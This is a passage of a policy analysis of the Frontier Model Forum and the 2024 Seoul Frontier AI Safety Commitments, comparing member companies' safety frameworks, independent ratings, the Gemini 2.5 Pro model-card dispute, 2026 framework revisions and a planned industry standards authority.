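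Several large developers are not members of the Forum. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, compares the published policies of 12 companies. Half of these companies are outside the Forum: xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. The Forum has no Chinese members, so DeepSeek and Alibaba, which publish the weights of powerful models, are not part of its information-sharing agreement.

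Meta's position on open weights has become less clear. In September 2026, *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) described the company's new Muse models as open source. In October, Meta launched Muse Wonder, which it said matched ChatGPT and Claude, but it had not said whether it would publish the weights, according to *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026). Open weights were hardly an issue for Amazon, which kept Titan's weights private.

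The members now disagree about how the industry should regulate itself. Three of the Forum's founders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, plan a separate body to set standards for testing, incident reporting and outside auditors, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), which cites The Information. They evidently think they need something that the Forum does not provide. They first wanted federal oversight of the new body but now intend to proceed without it. Zuckerberg, who had refused to join other companies' efforts to slow the pace of AI, instead drafted a one-page White House accord with no penalties or deadlines. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign it, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (2026).

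Clegg, who left Meta in early 2025, no longer thinks that voluntary arrangements will be enough. At the HumanX conference in Amsterdam on 24 September 2026, he said that "marking your own homework" could not go on for another 10 or 20 years (The Next Web, *Nick Clegg calls the EU AI Act a ‘dog’s dinner’*, 2026). He wanted baseline standards of transparency, testing and accountability for everybody. His main reason was public anger, which he saw in the cancellation of data centres. But in October he dismissed tech leaders' direst warnings as "apocalyptic hyperbole" (Lester, *AI warnings by tech leaders are ‘apocalyptic hyperbole’, says Sir Nick Clegg*, 2026).

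Clegg added that the standards need not include testing before release. If later testing finds a problem in a model that stays on its developer's servers, the developer can still fix the model or shut it down, but it cannot do that to copies of open weights that others have already downloaded.

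## What the members promised at Seoul and whether they kept it

Britain and South Korea hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024 as the successor to the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. It began the day after the Forum admitted Amazon and Meta. National leaders met by video on the first day and ministers on the second. The governments issued declarations, but the most specific promises came from 16 companies, which signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments) on the first day.

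The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the 16 signatories. Six were the Forum's members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other ten were Cohere, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Four more companies had joined by March 2025, according to METR.

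### The eight promises

Each company's basic duty was to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, which France held in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to show how the company kept eight numbered promises, grouped under three "outcomes". Promises I to V are about managing risk, VI is about accountability within the company, and VII and VIII are about openness to outsiders. The full wording is in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

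The commitments do not specify how to check whether members kept them, but for each promise there is some document or action that would be good evidence.

| Promise | Good evidence that a company kept it |
|---|---|
| I. Assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before deployment | Dated test results, published with each model |
| II. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and explain them with examples | Thresholds precise enough for an outsider to tell when a model has crossed one |
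| III. Explain how it will keep risks within the thresholds | Specific safeguards for each threshold, with tests of how well they work |
| IV. Set out what it will do when a model reaches a threshold, and stop if it cannot reduce the risk enough | A firm rule in the framework and, if the case arises, a model that the company held back |
| V. Keep improving its methods | Revised frameworks and published research |
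| VI. Assign responsibilities and resources | A named person or committee with the power to stop a release |
| VII. Be open about how it carries out promises I to VI | Reports on how it applied the framework to particular models |
| VIII. Explain how, if at all, outsiders help to assess its models and its compliance | The names of outside testers and the dates when they got access |

In Promise IV, the most demanding, the companies agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. However, each company sets its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether its safeguards are adequate. An outsider could prove a breach only if a company published a clear threshold and a test result above it, then released the model without adequate safeguards.

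The commitments also cover only frontier AI, which they define as models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This definition is narrower than the Forum's later one. Amazon's own models have lagged behind the leading ones, so the promises may have applied to few of them.

Promise VII exempts information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Companies may also change their approach if they publish their reasons.

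Apart from the eight promises, the signatories affirmed existing good practices, including red-teaming, sharing information, protecting unreleased weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and publicly reporting what models can and cannot do.

### The objection that the promises were voluntary

Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cited a discouraging precedent. Four large developers had agreed at the time of the Bletchley summit to let the UK's AI safety institute test their models before release, but Politico reported in late April 2024 that three had not yet provided access. Computer Weekly asked the British government whether voluntary promises were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones. A spokesperson answered neither question, saying instead that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" and were a historic first that would set a precedent for global standards.

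Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the commitments but said that regulation would have to accompany them.

California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, and the EU's code of practice requires its signatories to supply theirs to the European Commission's AI Office. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although what counts as a violation is still unclear. A vague framework is harder to violate, so the fines may also discourage companies from making precise promises.

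### The Forum's part

The Forum took part in the summit but did not sign the commitments, and its publications list includes no statement about them. In the British government's press release, Meserole said he looked forward to helping "turn the commitments into practice". There is no public evidence that the Forum helped draft the text, and South Korea's science minister credited the companies and the two host governments.

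The Forum's main contribution came later, when it began work on what a safety framework should contain. Its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* page dates the brief on the components of frameworks to 8 November 2024, three months before the deadline and early enough to help a company that was still writing its framework. The brief on thresholds came out on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. That was too late to help much with the first frameworks, except for members whose experts had taken part in the discussions behind it.

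The Frontier Model Forum later published technical reports on assessing dangerous capabilities, in April 2025, and on classifying risks and setting thresholds, in June. It also planned reports on safeguards and third-party assessments. It wanted the frameworks to be consistent enough for people to compare companies' assurances.

The information-sharing agreement of March 2025 was a step toward keeping another promise, "to work toward information sharing". About a year later, the Frontier Model Forum reported in its *Progress Update* that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum had set up legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law, and had used the shared material to develop guidance and test data on requests that could serve either harmless or dangerous purposes in biology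 and cybersecurity. It intended to try sharing information with frontier companies outside the Forum next.

The promise was modest, and the agreement clearly satisfies it. Its usefulness is harder to judge because the Forum did not say how many exchanges took place or give an example of a model that a company changed as a result.

### The six frameworks

All six members met the Paris deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had frameworks before Seoul (Google by only four days), so the commitments could have prompted first frameworks only from Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Of the ten other original signatories, only four (Cohere, G42, Naver and xAI) had published a framework for severe risks by December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

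In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and "the index" is the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 company ratings.

| Member | First framework | Main thresholds | When a model reaches one | Outside testing | Later revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | February 2025 | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research | No public release without adequate safeguards | Not rated in the index | METR listed none by December 2025 |
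| Anthropic | September 2023 | CBRN weapons, automated AI research | A pause if safeguards were not ready; more flexible responses since 2026 | Outside review of its risk reports under certain conditions | Several; dropped the pause pledge in February 2026 |
| Google | May 2024 | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research | No general release until an internal body accepts the remaining risk | Used outside testers, but the framework gives them no fixed role | February and September 2025, April 2026 |
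| Meta | February 2025 | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | In the first version, no release at "high" risk and no further development at "critical" | White House still pressing for access in June 2026 | Fuller version by mid-2026, with a weaker pause pledge according to the index |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy | A pause if it cannot reduce the risk enough | Not rated in the index | METR listed none by December 2025 |
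| OpenAI | December 2023 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Safeguards before release at "high" risk, and during development at "critical" | Strong, according to the index | Major revision in April 2025 |

The members therefore kept the promises that are easy to check. They published frameworks, each with thresholds and some account of what happens when a model reaches one. It is much less clear that these rules would stop a company from doing something it wanted to do.

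Promise IV covered further development as well as deployment. But when a model reaches a threshold for misuse, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires safeguards against misuse only before an external release. Google can keep developing the model and using it internally if it judges the weights secure enough.

Google may also consider whether rivals already offer equally capable models with few safeguards. If they do, Google reasons that releasing its own would add little risk. This is reasonable for one company, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest.

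### Independent assessments

METR has catalogued and compared the frameworks without scoring them. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers did the initial scoring, two more reviewed it, and the group published its reasons for every score.

Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%, followed by Meta (21%), Google (20%), and Microsoft and Amazon (18% each). A company that copied its peers' best practice on each criterion would have scored 54%.

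These low scores do not show that anyone broke the Seoul commitments. The criteria were much stricter than the promises, and Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so they could not tell whether a company did more or less in practice than it had written down. They also scored only whether a commitment was present, not its quality. This is why Meta scored slightly higher than Google, whose wording left it more discretion, although other assessments rank Google higher.

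One result bears directly on promise II. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept in terms that outsiders could verify. Companies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. The Seoul text required that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", and by that standard the frameworks were weak.

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, which cover more than safety frameworks. They used public documents, the companies' survey answers, and other evidence up to 3 June 2026. They did not grade Microsoft or Amazon. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta was fourth. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), the top three scored 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, on a scale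 where an A is worth 4. Anthropic also had the best grade for its safety framework, a B-, and no other company got more than a C+ in that category.

The grades depend heavily on the reviewers, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that several of them share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. But the index also made a more factual finding, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. The companies' published revisions largely support this.

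### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Google's head of product for Gemini explained that the release was "experimental", according to a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. In early April, Google told Fortune that it had tested the model internally before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (*Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card*, 2025). Google published a six-page card about three weeks after the release and a longer report in late June.

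That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. They complained about the delay, the lack of detail on outside testing, and Google's refusal to confirm whether the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) had tested the model. They wanted Google to publish evaluations on a fixed timetable and to treat any public availability as deployment (Nolan, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, 2025).

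Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. It later said it had given the institute the model only after the release on 25 March.

The lawmakers had the better case on openness, though not on every point. Promise I required an assessment before deployment, which Google said it had done, and called for outside evaluations only "as appropriate". But Google had also agreed, in promise VIII, to explain how outsiders were involved, if at all, and for months it would not. Its best defence is that the commitments set no deadline for the explanation, but this is a poor excuse when millions of people can already use the model.

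Other members had similar trouble. AI safety researchers criticised Meta's model card for Llama 4 as too thin. OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model" because its reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. That argument fits the Seoul definition, and this is one of the definition's weaknesses, since a company can release a very capable model without applying the promises to it if it has a better one.

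### Changes to the frameworks in 2026

Anthropic made the biggest change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), had committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this pledge with more flexible responses. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

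The new version also added public risk reports, with outside review in some cases. Anthropic has since revised the policy several more times, and its policy page links to marked-up copies showing the changes in the April and May versions.

Anthropic explained its decision at length, as the Seoul commitments required. The commitments allowed companies to change how they met the outcomes, but stopping work on a model that is too dangerous was part of the first outcome itself. A company that no longer promises to stop on its own has, on a plain reading, withdrawn from part of promise IV. Anthropic's argument about competitors is serious, because a pause by one company may achieve little if the others carry on. But that was equally true in May 2024, when the companies made the promise without making it conditional on what competitors did.

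OpenAI had already reserved the right in April 2025 to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

Google's April 2026 revision was mostly an improvement. It added lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm, and recommended stronger security against insiders and well-funded criminals. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research centre GovAI, welcomed both changes. The reviewer mainly complained that Google still did not say who could block a release or when it would bring in outside experts. Google's February 2025 version had been clearer because it named three internal councils, which the next version replaced with an "appropriate governance function".

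### The planned standards authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would do more than the Forum to define and check such promises. They hope to launch it by early 2027, Stan reported in September 2026. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for American brokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel them.

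The authority would work on testing, incident reports and auditors, and would also define what companies must do in practice to keep their existing voluntary promises, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (2026), a Chinese account of The Information's reporting. The Forum has published advice on several of these subjects, but it does not audit its members or rule on whether they have followed their frameworks. A qualified auditor with access to a company's internal test results could judge promises I to IV far better than anyone working from published documents.

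The planners had not set out any enforcement powers or decided whether the authority would test models itself, which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does. Federal law gives FINRA its powers, requires most brokers who deal with the public to join it, and puts it under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The White House's plan for a body with government involvement stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it. Without a law behind it, the authority could expel a company but could not stop it from releasing models.

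The planners do not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta and many developers of open models, although their models could come under the standards later if they became capable enough. Some people in the industry worry that the authority would make it harder for such competitors to influence the standards. One person who had been involved in the Forum's work doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies to respond to public concern.
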